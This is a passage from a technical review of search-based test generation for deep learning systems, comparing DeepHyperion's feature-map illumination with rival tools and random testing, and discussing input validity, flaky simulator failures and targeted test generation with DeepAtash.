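### Counting the inputs that rivals discard

The follow-up study made the comparison fairer by counting the competing tools' results in two ways. The black-box count includes only the inputs a tool returns to its user. The white-box count includes every input the tool generated during the run, including those it later discarded.

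For DeepHyperion, both counts give the same map, because a filled cell stays filled and a correct input can't replace a failure. AsFault also has a single count, because it returns every road it generates. DLFuzz returns all its failures, so its white-box count adds only images the classifier labelled correctly.

The choice between white-box and black-box counts mattered most for DeepJanus, whose white-box count for the car included significantly more mapped misbehaviours. The table compares the white-box results with those of DeepHyperion-CS, the version of DeepHyperion that favours productive parents.

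| Map | Mapped misbehaviours | Filled cells |
|---|---|---|
| All three digit maps | DeepHyperion-CS found more | DeepHyperion-CS filled more |
| Car: lateral position, turn count | DeepHyperion-CS found more | DeepHyperion-CS filled more |
| Car: lateral position, steering variation | No significant difference | DeepHyperion-CS filled more |
| Car: steering variation, curvature | No significant difference | DeepHyperion-CS filled more |

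In the first study, DeepHyperion had led by 48.3 cells on the map of lateral position and steering variation. Part of that lead probably came from not counting the roads that DeepJanus discarded. But the researchers also trained the driving network on different roads in the two studies, and the maps covered different ranges. DeepHyperion-CS averaged only a little over 20 failing cells on its best driving map, compared with 53.4 in the first study, so the two studies' numbers can't show how much of the change came from the new way of counting.

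A result of "no significant difference" doesn't prove the tools are equally good either. The researchers based the number of driving runs on what they needed to compare the two versions of DeepHyperion, and that number may have been too small to detect a moderate difference from DeepJanus.

Even where the tools found similar numbers of failing cells, DeepHyperion-CS filled more cells overall. DeepJanus searches near the boundary of failure, and the two inputs in a pair usually share a cell, so most of the cells it fills are failing cells. DeepHyperion-CS also filled cells where it found no failure. Unlike blank cells, these give a developer some idea of where the failing region ends.

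The illumination tools still had a clear lead on digits when measured by the white-box count. DeepHyperion-CS found more than 200 mapped misbehaviours on each map, and it filled about three times as many cells as DeepJanus on the map of rotation and discontinuity. Both versions of DeepHyperion overtook DeepJanus and DLFuzz within the first three minutes of the one-hour runs.

The search did well to find this many failing cells, provided that the images are still recognisable as 5s. DLFuzz was unlikely to find as many, because its pixel changes seldom move a digit to another cell.

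### Why AsFault found almost nothing

AsFault found almost no failures in any run. Zohdinasab and colleagues suggest it may work better at higher speeds and on longer roads. They trained the network on drives at no more than 25 kilometres an hour, and a slow car has more time to recover from a steering error.

AsFault also normally makes longer roads than the other tools. To put its results on the same maps, the researchers cut each road into segments and placed each segment separately, so one drive could fill several cells. That helped AsFault, but its drives also took longer, so it made fewer in the ten hours. The researchers also replaced AsFault's original failure rule with the one the other tools used.

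The outcome shows that AsFault was a poor choice for these conditions, but it shows little about worst-case search in general. Worst-case search is usually criticised for finding many versions of the same failure, and AsFault found too few failures to check whether they were alike.

### The advantage of choosing the axes

Both studies score the tools on maps that only DeepHyperion was designed to fill. When DeepHyperion makes a digit with a new combination of rotation and boldness, it keeps that digit and can continue searching from it, whereas DeepJanus's search doesn't reward reaching the same cell of the map. DeepHyperion also ran a separate search for each pair of axes. The first study's totals list only one DeepJanus result for each system, so the researchers seem to have placed the same DeepJanus runs on every map.

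Zohdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that the rival tools have a different purpose, and they introduced the white-box count partly for this reason. They also used the settings that had worked best in each rival's own study, and in their first study they asked the rivals' developers when those settings weren't clear. They add that DeepJanus explicitly rewards diversity.

These replies make it unlikely that the rivals lost because of bad settings or hidden results. The scoring system still puts DeepJanus at a disadvantage, because DeepJanus rewards a different kind of diversity, measured by the Euclidean distance between inputs. Two 5s can be far apart by that measure, for instance because one has a much longer top stroke, and still have similar boldness and rotation. The map would then put them in the same cell, even though DeepJanus would treat them as different.

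DeepHyperion's lead is meaningful for a team that chose boldness and rotation because it needs to know how its classifier handles them, since filling that map is the team's goal. A team that wants to find as many separate faults as possible has more reason to be sceptical, because the faults may have nothing to do with those two features.

A fairer test would score every tool on axes that none of the searches used. For example, the researchers could run DeepHyperion with rotation and boldness as its axes, then place all the digits it generated on an axis for discontinuity. This would take little computation for digits, since a program can calculate the extra feature without running the classifier again. If DeepHyperion still found failures in more cells than DeepJanus, that would be better evidence that it finds more varied failures.

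### Failures beyond the training data

The DeepHyperion studies compare the inputs found by the search with the training data, which is the closest they come to a random baseline. Nobody collected the training data to make the system fail, so the comparison shows what the search adds to an ordinary collection of examples.

Zohdinasab and colleagues put the training data on the same kind of map and defined two measures. Filled cell expansion is the number of cells that the search filled but the training data did not. Mapped misbehaviour expansion is the number of cells where the search found a failure but the training data had none, either because the cell held no training data or because the system handled every training example in it correctly.

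| Training data in the cell | Search result | What it adds to |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only correct behaviour | Filled cell expansion |
| None | A failure | Both measures |
| Only correct behaviour | A failure | Mapped misbehaviour expansion |
| A failure | A failure | Neither |

The next table gives the average number of new failing cells that DeepHyperion-CS found, split by whether the training data already covered the cell.

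| System | Axes | Training data had no input there | Training data had only correct behaviour there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Discontinuity, boldness | 101.1 | 60.9 |
| Digits | Rotation, boldness | 19.7 | 19.6 |
| Digits | Rotation, discontinuity | 127.8 | 48.3 |
| Car | Lateral position, steering variation | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Car | Lateral position, turn count | 11.2 | 9.5 |
| Car | Steering variation, curvature | 12.1 | 0.0 |

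The last column is especially useful to a developer. In about 61 cells on the map of discontinuity and boldness, the training set contained 5s and the classifier read them all correctly, but the search still found one that it misread. A developer who only checked whether the training set included thin, broken 5s would have concluded that it covered them.

But the classifier was trained on those images, so its success on them is no surprise. A fairer comparison would use images it hadn't seen during training. Some of the 61 cells might then contain failures without any search.

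The comparison with training data favours the search even more for the car, because that data came from only 20 roads, which can fill at most 20 cells if each road counts once. A ten-hour search can test ten times as many roads. Zohdinasab and colleagues report that DeepHyperion-CS filled up to 200% more cells than the training data on the map of steering variation and curvature, but a few hundred random roads would probably also fill many more cells than the 20 training roads did.

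The small number of training roads also explains some of the zeros and low values in the last column, because the roads occupied so few cells that the search had little chance of finding failures there. On the axes for steering variation and curvature, it found no failures in those cells, which is mildly reassuring about roads that resemble the training roads.

The researchers conclude that failures are harder to expose in cells where the training data behaved correctly, because the counts of failing cells are generally lower there. This doesn't follow, because the counts also depend on how many cells of each kind the search tested. Suppose the search filled 200 cells outside the training data and 80 inside. Then 101 failing cells would be about half of those outside, and 61 would be about three-quarters of those inside, so failures would be easier to find inside.

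DeepHyperion-CS found more than 200 failing cells on every digit map, but the row for rotation and boldness lists only 39 new ones. By the definition of a new failing cell, the training data must already have had failures in the other 160 or more. That would require at least 160 misread training images, which is hard to reconcile with a classifier that misread only about twenty of the 10,000 test images. Perhaps the researchers redrew the maps with wider ranges when they added the training data, which would merge neighbouring cells and lower the counts.

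### Why random testing is a serious rival

Random testing needs no fitness function, scaling factors or choice of parents, and it can't get stuck near the first failure it finds. If it covers failures as well as a more elaborate search, a tester could generate random inputs, sort them into cells afterwards and get a usable map with less effort.

*Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* (Sorokin, Safin and Nejati, 2024) compared random testing with Pareto-based searches, which are similar to DeepJanus and pursue several goals at once. These searches prefer inputs that no other input matches or beats on every goal. Such inputs make up the Pareto front.

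The researchers argue that such searches can miss failures. With two goals, the best compromises usually lie along a curve, but the failures can fill a whole area. A search that closes in on the curve will leave most of that area unexplored.

One test system was an industrial program that parks a car automatically. In the simulated scenario, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, and the search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and when the pedestrian starts walking. The car fails if it gets too close to the pedestrian while moving too fast. The other was a digit classifier with the same Keras design that the DeepHyperion studies used.

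Because the parking scenario has only three variables, the researchers could map its failures almost completely. They tried 25 values of each variable in every combination, which took 15,625 simulations and about 43 hours. Under the loosest of their three failure rules, 558 of these tests (3.6%) failed.

These known failures served as a reference for judging each method. For every known failure, the researchers measured the distance to the nearest failure that the method had found, then averaged the distances:

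average distance = (1/|*Z*|) · Σ min ‖*z* − *x*‖

The sum runs over every known failure *z* in the reference set *Z*, and *x* is the failure nearest to *z* that the method found. A lower value is better. A method can't improve it much by finding hundreds of failures in one place, because the known failures elsewhere remain just as far away.

Each method had 2,000 simulations per run. For the loosest failure rule, the table shows the number of failures from one run and the average distance over ten runs.

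| Method | Failures in one run | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| NSGA-II, a widely used genetic algorithm | 429 | 0.231 |
| NSGA-II with extra diversity | 137 | 0.153 |
| OMOPSO, a swarm algorithm | 57 | 0.106 |
| Random testing | 89 | 0.073 |

NSGA-II found almost five times as many failures as random testing but covered much less of the failing region. Its failures formed tight clusters, while the 89 found by random testing were spread out. The version with extra diversity borrowed two ideas from DeepJanus, rewarding inputs that were far from earlier ones and replacing weak inputs with new random ones. These changes helped, but random testing still did better.

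Random testing also gave a reasonable estimate of the failure rate. It found failures in 89 of 2,000 tests, or 4.5%, close to the 3.6% on the full grid. Estimating the rate the same way from NSGA-II's tests would give 21%.

Sorokin and colleagues repeated the comparison with stricter failure rules and with digits. Random testing was significantly better in 15 of the 18 comparisons with the three search methods. The other three, all for the parking system under the stricter rules, showed no significant difference. Random testing finds few failures when they are very rare. Under the strictest rule, it found 10 in one run, while NSGA-II found 111.

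The geometric argument is probably only part of the explanation. The researchers counted every failure each search found, including those not on the final Pareto front. The searches may simply have kept generating inputs near failures they had already found, a simpler explanation that fits their plots well.

### What this means for illumination search

Sorokin and colleagues did not test DeepHyperion, because it isn't Pareto-based. DeepHyperion keeps only one input per cell, which is meant to prevent the clustering they observed, so their results don't show that random testing would beat it. But the results do weaken the evidence from the comparisons with DeepJanus. If a search like DeepJanus covers failures no better than random testing, a tool can beat DeepJanus without beating random testing.

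They also object to how the DeepHyperion studies measure coverage. No one has the complete set of failing cells, so testers who find 53 can't know whether the total is 60 or 300. Their own method can find the total, but only for small problems, because a road with ten control points has far too many combinations to test on a grid.

Random testing had an advantage in these experiments because the reference tests were spread evenly over the input values, and random testing draws evenly from the same values. But inputs that a generator draws evenly may nearly all land in one row of a feature map, as the example of roads with eight bends showed. A random tester could therefore do very well on Sorokin and colleagues' measure and still leave most of a feature map empty.

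Fontaine and Nikolaidis's robot-arm experiment is more direct evidence, because it compared MAP-Elites with random testing on the same feature map. MAP-Elites filled 62% more cells than the worst-case optimiser but only 30% more than random testing. If the researchers had left out random testing, as the DeepHyperion studies did, the benefit of MAP-Elites would have looked about twice as large.

### Random baselines in other driving tests

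A review by Sorokin and colleagues reports that earlier comparisons of random testing with search gave mixed results. Humeniuk and colleagues tested a lane-keeping system and found that random roads were more diverse than those generated by the genetic algorithm NSGA-II. Ebadi and colleagues found the opposite when they tested a driving system with a different genetic algorithm. The two groups measured diversity differently, so their findings don't necessarily conflict. Feldt and Poulding counted the cells covered in a feature map and found that random testing and optimisation covered a similar number.

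*Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) deliberately tried to cover different driving situations, which is close to the aim of a feature map. It planted seven faults in a simulated car's software and drove the car through generated road networks. Networks designed to cover more situations exposed 5.05 faults on average, compared with 4.50 for random networks. About 27% of the designed networks and 20% of the random ones exposed all seven.

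The researchers did not consider this difference practically significant. But random testing had particular trouble with two faults that appeared only during overtaking, and deliberate coverage should help in such cases. A fault can go undetected for a long time if random tests seldom produce the situation that triggers it, even if the average number of faults per network is nearly the same.

More complicated searches don't always do better either. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes a repeat of an earlier experiment with MORLOT, a tester that learns by trial and error how to make a driving system break its requirements. Over 20 repetitions, MORLOT and one version of random testing made the system break similar numbers of requirements. Random testing with a different configuration setting did significantly worse than both. The configuration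 of the random baseline can evidently matter as much as the choice between random testing and a learned strategy.

Guided search is also clearly better for some tasks. *TESTNAV* (2026) looked for combinations of disturbances that harm a system's performance a lot while changing its input very little. In one reported case, its Pareto-based search scored 0.704 for how quickly it found the best combinations, compared with 0.510 for random testing. This doesn't contradict the parking experiment, because the goal here was to find the Pareto front, and a search can be good at finding the best compromises but poor at covering all the failures.

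### More failures or more kinds of failure?

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, counted both failures and kinds of failure. They tested two driving programs on a simulated two-lane highway with one other car, which tries to cause a crash without driving unreasonably. The other car first learns to cause crashes. The tool then replays the car's successful manoeuvres from different starting positions and speeds, chosen either by a genetic algorithm or at random.

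To identify kinds of failure, the researchers described each crash as a sequence of events, such as the other car cutting in and then braking. They counted how many events they had to add, remove or replace to turn one sequence into another, and grouped crashes with similar sequences. This sorted the roughly 200 distinct failures for each driving program into about 12 groups.

The genetic algorithm found more failures than random choice for both programs, and 31% more for one of them. But it found only about 10% more groups, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. Most of the extra failures therefore seem to have been more examples of patterns that random choice also found. With as few as ten runs per method, the experiment could have missed a small real difference.

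The random version started from manoeuvres that had already caused crashes, unlike ordinary random testing. Choosing all of the other car's actions at random produced significantly fewer valid failures than planning them with a genetic algorithm. This suggests that some guidance helps to find failures, but that random variation may then be enough to reveal most kinds of failure.

The same could be true of feature maps. Once DeepHyperion has a few failing roads, it isn't obvious how much its selection rule and its continued random changes each contribute to filling the rest of the map. Comparing it with a version that made the same changes but ignored the map when choosing which roads to keep would help separate the two effects.

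### How to compare the maps with random testing

DeepHyperion generates random roads as its seeds, so it already has most of what a comparison with random roads would need. A tester could keep that generator running for the full ten hours, place all its roads on the map, and compare the filled cells and mapped misbehaviours with those from an illumination run. At two minutes a drive, this would give about 300 random roads per run.

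The result would depend on the road generator. If it seldom makes gentle roads, illumination search will easily beat random testing on that part of the map. A stronger baseline would first choose how sharp the bends may be and then draw a road within that limit. This would still be random testing, but it would spread the roads more evenly along the curvature axis. It can't do the same for behavioural features such as steering variation.

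It would also help if someone other than the tool's developers chose the axes, as the organisers did in the 2023 driving-test competition that Biagiola and colleagues ran. Developers could enter an illumination tool and a random generator in such a contest without knowing the axes in advance, which would remove the advantage DeepHyperion had in its own studies.

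## Checking that a mapped failure is real

A cell marked as failing can mislead a developer in two ways. The input may be unfair, such as an image that the program counts as a 5 but people read as a 6. Or the simulator may have caused the failure, and the same network would have kept the car in its lane in a different simulator. The map stores an input for every failing cell, so a tester can check for both problems after the search.

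### How often people reject generated images

Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a person who knows the domain can confidently give it a label from that domain. For an animal classifier, an oddly altered picture of a dog is valid if people can still recognise the dog, but a picture of a car is not.

A valid image can still have the wrong expected label, for example when a generator changes a 5 into a clear 6. The researchers therefore checked separately whether each image still matched its original label.

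Five generators were tested. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels, Sinvad and Feature Perturbations change the internal numbers from which a generative network produces an image, and DeepJanus changes a model of the input. Each tool produced 100 misclassified images from handwritten 5s and 100 from 5s in photographs of house numbers. Each tool except DeepJanus also produced 20 from the class "pizza". DeepJanus was left out because it has no input model for photographs of objects.

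The researchers recruited 220 people on Mechanical Turk, and two of them labelled each image or marked it as outside the domain. The first number in the table is the percentage of images that people considered valid, excluding those the two disagreed on. The second is the percentage of valid images that kept their label.

| Generator | What it changes | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Pizza photographs |
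|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 81 / 92 | 77 / 79 | 90 / 94 |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100 / 99 | 96 / 50 | 100 / 95 |
| Sinvad | Generative network | 100 / 58 | 90 / 9 | 60 / 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | Generative network | 99 / 54 | 81 / 46 | 100 / 100 |
| DeepJanus | Input model | 100 / 93 | 61 / 9 | not tested |

On handwritten digits, the two generative tools made images that nearly everyone accepted as digits. But over 40% of these images no longer looked like a 5, so the classifier may well have been right about them.

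DeepHyperion wasn't part of the study, but DeepJanus is the best substitute because it uses the same input model for digits. Both assessors accepted 96 of its 100 handwritten images as digits, and 93% of those kept their label, so about 89 of the 100 reported failures were genuine. For house numbers, only about four were. The input model traces outlines, so it turned colour photographs into black and white shapes that were often hard to read. The good result for handwriting therefore depends on how simple those images are.

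Two later studies found lower rates even for simple images. In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024) showed ten DeepJanus digits to about 20 people, who could select every digit they recognised in each image. They recognised at least one digit 83% of the time and the original digit 69% of the time. Chen and colleagues, whose XMutant tool moves the same kind of curves, report that people considered about 90% of its failing inputs valid and that about 70% kept their label.

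As a first guess, between one in ten and one in three of the failures on a digit map could be false. The real share for DeepHyperion could be higher or lower, because it is designed to search for unusual combinations of features.

### Why ambiguous digits collect at the edges

A search can lower a digit's fitness by finding a clear 5 that the classifier handles badly, or by making the 5 look like another digit. The fitness value doesn't show which of these happened.

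A better classifier misreads fewer clear 5s, so a larger share of its failures will be digits that are no longer 5s. Riccio and Tonella found signs of this in an earlier study with human assessors, where failing inputs were more likely to be invalid if the system under test was good.

The problem should be worst at the edges of a map. Ordinary handwriting includes many clear 5s with average boldness and little tilt, but very few with extremely thick strokes or a sharp lean. If hardly any clear 5s belong in a cell, the search will fill it with an ambiguous one, because any mutant, however distorted, can fill an empty cell. Mutants of that digit can then drift further out.

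The bold 5s with closed loops may be an example, since the answer "6" is a misbehaviour only if people still see a 5.

The distance limit and the fitness cap in DeepHyperion-CS restrain this drift, but the distance limit weights all pixels equally. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it allows three black pixels to turn white, which can be enough to close a narrow gap and turn a 5 into a 6.

None of these studies sorted people's judgements by map cell, so the drift towards the edges is an inference from how the search works. A tester could measure it by asking people to label equal-sized samples from the middle and the edges of a map.

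### Why automated validators don't replace people

Riccio and Tonella also tried two programs that check whether an image is valid. Both use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images less accurately, so the program can reject an image when the reconstruction error is above a threshold.

SelfOracle sets its threshold using only the training images. In this study, the researchers set it so that SelfOracle should wrongly reject only 0.01% of normal images. The other program, DAIV, also needs images from a different domain, such as clothing when the task is recognising digits, and picks the threshold that best separates the two sets.

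The researchers describe the match with human judgement as good, with an average accuracy of 78%. But in their detailed counts, people considered nearly 90% of the images valid, so a program that accepted every image would have been more accurate than either validator.

Both validators accepted all 19 handwritten images that people called invalid. People considered every handwritten image that the validators rejected to be valid. Many of these rejected images had faint noise in the background, which is always black in the training images. The validators accepted every pizza photograph, including the six that people rejected.

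SelfOracle rejected 75 of the 76 house numbers made by DeepJanus on which people had agreed. Its only correct rejections in the study were 29 DeepJanus house numbers.

These validators check whether an image resembles the training data, so they can't detect a changed label, such as a 5 that has become a perfect 6. This is probably the most common kind of false failure in a digit map, and a person can spot it in seconds.

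### Validity of images from newer generative models

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5. In a GAN, one network learns to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The same genetic algorithm altered the images for all three kinds of model, and 364 people judged the results.

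The next table shows how many of the misclassified images were valid and had kept their label when the algorithm made its larger changes.

| Images | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| Teddy bears | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
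| Pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

These numbers are stricter than Riccio and Tonella's percentages, because an image on which the two assessors disagreed counts against the generator.

The diffusion model worked best for photographs of objects and worst for digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that its original training on colour images made it hard to adapt to small grey ones. They found no clear evidence that larger changes made images less valid overall. For house numbers, though, the diffusion model's genuine failures dropped from 15 of 66 with small changes to 4 of 95 with large ones.

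The results for pizza and teddy bears are relevant to DeepTheia, whose experiments used the same two classes and the same version of Stable Diffusion. In those results, 86% of the pizza failures were genuine, compared with only 53% of the teddy bear failures. DeepTheia may preserve labels better because it uses a reference photograph, but a failing cell in a teddy bear map is not reliable evidence of a real failure until someone has looked at its images.

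### Roads that are unfair and drives that fail by chance

DeepHyperion's checks on the shape of a road don't show whether any driver could keep the car in its lane. A simple test is to run the simulator's autopilot, which knows the road's exact shape, on the same road. If the autopilot also leaves the lane, the failure isn't good evidence against the network.

A fair road can still produce a false failure because simulated drives can turn out differently when repeated. Small differences in timing between the simulator and the driving software can change the car's path. Testers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the test or the system.

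*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) cites a study by Amini and colleagues that found that flaky tests are common in driving simulators. In a preliminary check, Sorokin and colleagues drove 16 roads ten times in each of three simulators. The car never failed, but its greatest distance from the lane's centre varied by up to about 0.7 metres between runs.

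That is a lot compared with the 10 centimetres at which DeepHyperion-CS stops distinguishing between failures. The setups differ, but a road stored as a narrow failure could easily pass on a second attempt.

Illumination search makes chance failures more likely to appear on the map because it keeps the worst result in each cell. Suppose the car leaves the lane by chance on 5% of drives, and the search tries 30 similar roads in one cell. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. The map would probably mark the cell as failing, although the car drives roads of that kind correctly 95% of the time.

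### Combining the maps of two simulators

Repeating a drive in the same simulator can't reveal an error that the simulator makes every time. In *Two is Better Than One*, Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023) therefore ran DeepHyperion in two simulators, BeamNG and Udacity, which they call "digital siblings", and combined the maps. The axes were the road's number of turns and maximum curvature, so a road belongs in the same cell in both simulators.

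The procedure has five steps:

1. Train one driving network on equal numbers of images from each simulator, so that it can drive in all of them.
2. Run DeepHyperion several times in each simulator, and place the resulting roads on one map per simulator.
3. Drive the roads found in each simulator in the other one as well.
4. For each simulator, calculate the share of all the roads in a cell on which the car failed. If it failed on *n*₁ of the *N*₁ roads from one search and *n*₂ of the *N*₂ roads from the other, the share is (*n*₁ + *n*₂) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂).
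5. Multiply the two simulators' shares to get the value of the cell in the combined map.

In this invented cell, the simulators disagree:

| Roads in the cell | Failures in BeamNG | Failures in Udacity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 found in BeamNG | 0 | 2 |
| 6 found in Udacity | 1 | 6 |
| All 10 | 1 (0.10) | 8 (0.80) |

The combined value is 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08. A tester who used only Udacity would see this cell as one of the darkest on the map, but it is nearly white on the combined map.

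The study had a similar case in the cell for roads with three turns and a curvature of 0.25. The car failed there in Udacity but never in BeamNG, so the combined value was zero. It also passed every test from that cell in the reference simulator. In the cell for roads with one turn and a curvature of 0.23, the car failed on every road in both Udacity and BeamNG, and on half of them in the reference simulator.

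Biagiola and colleagues chose to multiply the shares, a cautious rule, because tests on real vehicles are expensive. But the rule can hide real problems. If the car fails on 60% of a cell's roads in both simulators, the combined value is only 0.36, even though the simulators agree perfectly.

The combined value can also suggest that the simulators agree on failures when they don't. If the car fails on five of ten roads in BeamNG and on the other five in Udacity, the combined value is 0.25, but the car failed on no road in both. Since the car drives every road in both simulators, a tester could avoid these problems by counting the roads where it fails in both.

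### How well the combined map predicted failures

The reference was a digital twin, a simulator built to reproduce one particular vehicle. The vehicle was a Donkey Car, a 1:16-scale electric model car. The researchers drove all the roads in the twin, not with the physical car, so the link to real driving is indirect. It depends on earlier work they cite, in which the steering angles of three networks had much the same distribution on the physical car and in the twin.

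The comparison covered three network designs, DAVE-2, Chauffeur and Epoch. Each had one version that drove with ordinary simulator images and another that drove with images altered to look like photographs of a real test track. The table shows the correlation between the failure shares on each map and those in the twin.

| Network and images | BeamNG alone | Udacity alone | Combined map |
|---|---|---|---|
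| DAVE-2, simulated | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.710 |
| Chauffeur, simulated | 0.733 | 0.588 | 0.700 |
| Epoch, simulated | 0.561 | 0.428 | 0.571 |
| DAVE-2, realistic | 0.391 | 0.377 | 0.457 |
| Chauffeur, realistic | 0.417 | 0.337 | 0.422 |
| Epoch, realistic | 0.469 | 0.521 | 0.450 |
| Average | 0.537 | 0.472 | 0.552 |

The combined map had the highest correlation in four of the six cases, but two of those leads were tiny. In the last row of individual results, it did worse than either simulator alone.

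The researchers also used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well each map identified the cells that contained a failure in the twin. A perfect map scores 1, and a random one scores roughly the proportion of cells that contain a failure. The averages were 0.597 for the combined map, 0.583 for BeamNG and 0.500 for Udacity. The combined map was again best in four of six cases.

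Biagiola and colleagues conclude that combining the two simulators predicts failures better than using either alone. On average, the combination was only slightly better than BeamNG but clearly better than Udacity. Its main benefit is that testers avoid depending on the worse simulator when they don't know in advance which one is closer to the real vehicle.

Moderate correlations also limit what the map can predict. They were between 0.42 and 0.46 with realistic images, so a straight-line fit would explain only about a fifth of the variation between cells in the twin.

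### Searching in two simulators at once

The digital-siblings method compares simulators only after both searches have ended, so each search can spend hours refining failures that don't occur in the other simulator. Sorokin and colleagues addressed this with MultiSim, which tests every road in two simulators during the search. MultiSim is a genetic search with several goals, not an illumination search. It looks for roads that differ from earlier ones and on which the car drives about equally badly in both simulators.

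The researchers tested three driving networks with every pairing of the BeamNG, Udacity and Donkey Car simulators. They placed the failing roads on a map of turns and curvature and picked three at random from each failing cell. They then ran the car on each road five times in a simulator that the search hadn't used, and counted a failure as "valid" only if the car failed all five times. "Confirmed failure" is a clearer name, because a valid failure in this sense is different from a valid input.

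On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures passed this check, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for searches in a single simulator. (The digital-siblings runs here used the same genetic search as MultiSim, not DeepHyperion.)

The choice of simulators affected MultiSim's rate more than these averages show. With BeamNG and Donkey, the rate was 99% for DAVE-2 and 98% for a transformer-based network. For the third network, TCP, which also uses a planned route, the rate was only about 25% with the same pair but 80% with BeamNG and Udacity. A tester can't know beforehand which pair will suit a new system.

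MultiSim's rate is also higher partly because its failures have already occurred in two simulators before the check, while those from an ordinary search have occurred in only one. The number of confirmed failures found in the same time is a fairer comparison. By that measure, searching in Udacity alone did about as well for DAVE-2 as MultiSim's best pair of simulators.

It is reasonable to search in one simulator and filter the failures afterwards. Sorokin and colleagues report that their searches took about 1,395 hours in total, while checking more than 6,000 failing tests took just over 25 hours. They recommend that anyone using a single simulator at least rerun the final failures in a second one.

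#### Predicting disagreement

They also tried to save time with a surrogate model that predicts from a road's shape whether two simulators will disagree about it. The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The search skipped a road if the predicted probability of disagreement was above 0.7. The table compares runs with and without the model, using BeamNG and Donkey.

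| Network | Confirmed failures, without → with | Share confirmed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 → 25.3 | 98.5% → 92.9% |
| Transformer | 15.5 → 15.8 | 98.1% → 97.9% |
| TCP | 4.1 → 8.3 | 25.9% → 44.3% |

The reported average gain is about 38%, but nearly all of it comes from TCP, where the number of confirmed failures doubled. The gains for the other two networks were 10% and 2%. Results varied less from run to run for all three networks. The surrogate learned from ten earlier runs for each network, so it saves time only if the tester already has such data or plans many more searches.

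Skipping the roads that the surrogate flags saves effort, but it also makes a feature map less informative. On the DAVE-2 map, most of the flagged roads lay between the failing and non-failing cells, and these roads show where the car starts to become unreliable.

### An order for the checks

It makes sense to start with the cheapest checks, so that people and second simulators deal only with failures that might be real.

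1. **Rerun the failure.** A digit classifier normally gives the same answer to the same image, so this step is for driving. Take up to three failing roads from each failing cell, drive each five times in the original simulator and record how often the car fails. Requiring five failures out of five is strict: it would reject 41% of roads on which the car fails nine times in ten.
2. **Judge whether the input is fair.** Ask two people to label each image without telling them the expected answer, and keep the failure only if both give the original label. For a road, let the autopilot drive it.
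3. **Repeat the drive in a second simulator,** preferably one with a different physics engine. If the results differ, watch both drives. Sorokin and colleagues noticed that the car in BeamNG sometimes moved into the left lane on short stretches before a left turn, while in Donkey it stayed in its lane. Keep such a failure on a separate list, because the second simulator may be the one that's wrong.
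4. **Redraw the map with the confirmed failures only.** A cell is a sound basis for collecting new training data if several of its inputs passed the checks and they aren't all variants of one seed. If only one passed, generate more tests in that cell first.

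## Generating more tests for a chosen cell and retraining

A finished map stores one input per cell, but a classifier needs more than one thin, left-leaning 5 to learn to recognise similar ones. Saving every input from the search gives the tester more examples, but a search that covers the whole map may still produce only one or two failures in the chosen cell.

Developers may not learn which cell matters until after release. If users write in ways that the training data hardly covered, the classifier makes more mistakes in use than it did in testing. Researchers call this the shift from development to operation. A developer can look for it by placing inputs from real use on the same map as the training data and finding cells that are common in use but rare in training. If the map uses structural features, the developer doesn't need the correct labels for those inputs.

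*DeepAtash* (Zohdinasab, Riccio and Tonella, 2023) introduced a tool of the same name that generates inputs that make the network fail within one chosen cell. The developer can then fine-tune the network by training it a little longer on the original data plus the new inputs.

### How DeepAtash aims at a cell

The tester gives DeepAtash a target cell, such as 2 to 6 on the first feature and 6 to 8 on the second. The search then works like this:

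1. Pick a starting population of 100 seeds at random.
2. Copy every input in the population and mutate the copies.
3. Replace up to ten of the worst inputs in the population with new ones made from unused seeds, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
4. Score all the inputs on three objectives.
5. Offer the archive every input that lies in the target cell or directly next to it.
6. Keep the best 100 inputs as the next population, and go back to step 2 until the time runs out.
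7. Return the failing inputs in the archive and discard the others.

The first objective is distance to the target, counted in cells. If the target runs from *l* to *u* on one axis, its width is *s* = *u* − *l*. The distance of a value *f* on that axis is

- ⌈(*l* − *f*)/*s*⌉ if *f* is below the target
- 0 if *f* is inside it
- ⌈(*f* − *u*)/*s*⌉ if *f* is above it

where the brackets mean rounding up. The total is the sum over the axes. For the target [2:6] by [6:8], take an input at (8, 3). On the first axis it is 2 above a range 4 wide, and ⌈2/4⌉ = 1. On the second it is 3 below a range 2 wide, and ⌈3/2⌉ = 2. The input is therefore 1 + 2 = 3 cells away. A value exactly on the upper limit counts as one cell away, because it belongs to the next cell.

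The second objective is closeness to failure, measured by the same fitness function as in DeepHyperion. The third is difference, the distance between an input and the most similar one already in the archive. Without it, the search could fill the archive with near-copies of one failing digit.

Zohdinasab and colleagues tried two search strategies. The single-objective version selects the next population only by distance to the target. The multi-objective version uses NSGA-II to optimise all three objectives at once.

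### Which inputs the archive keeps

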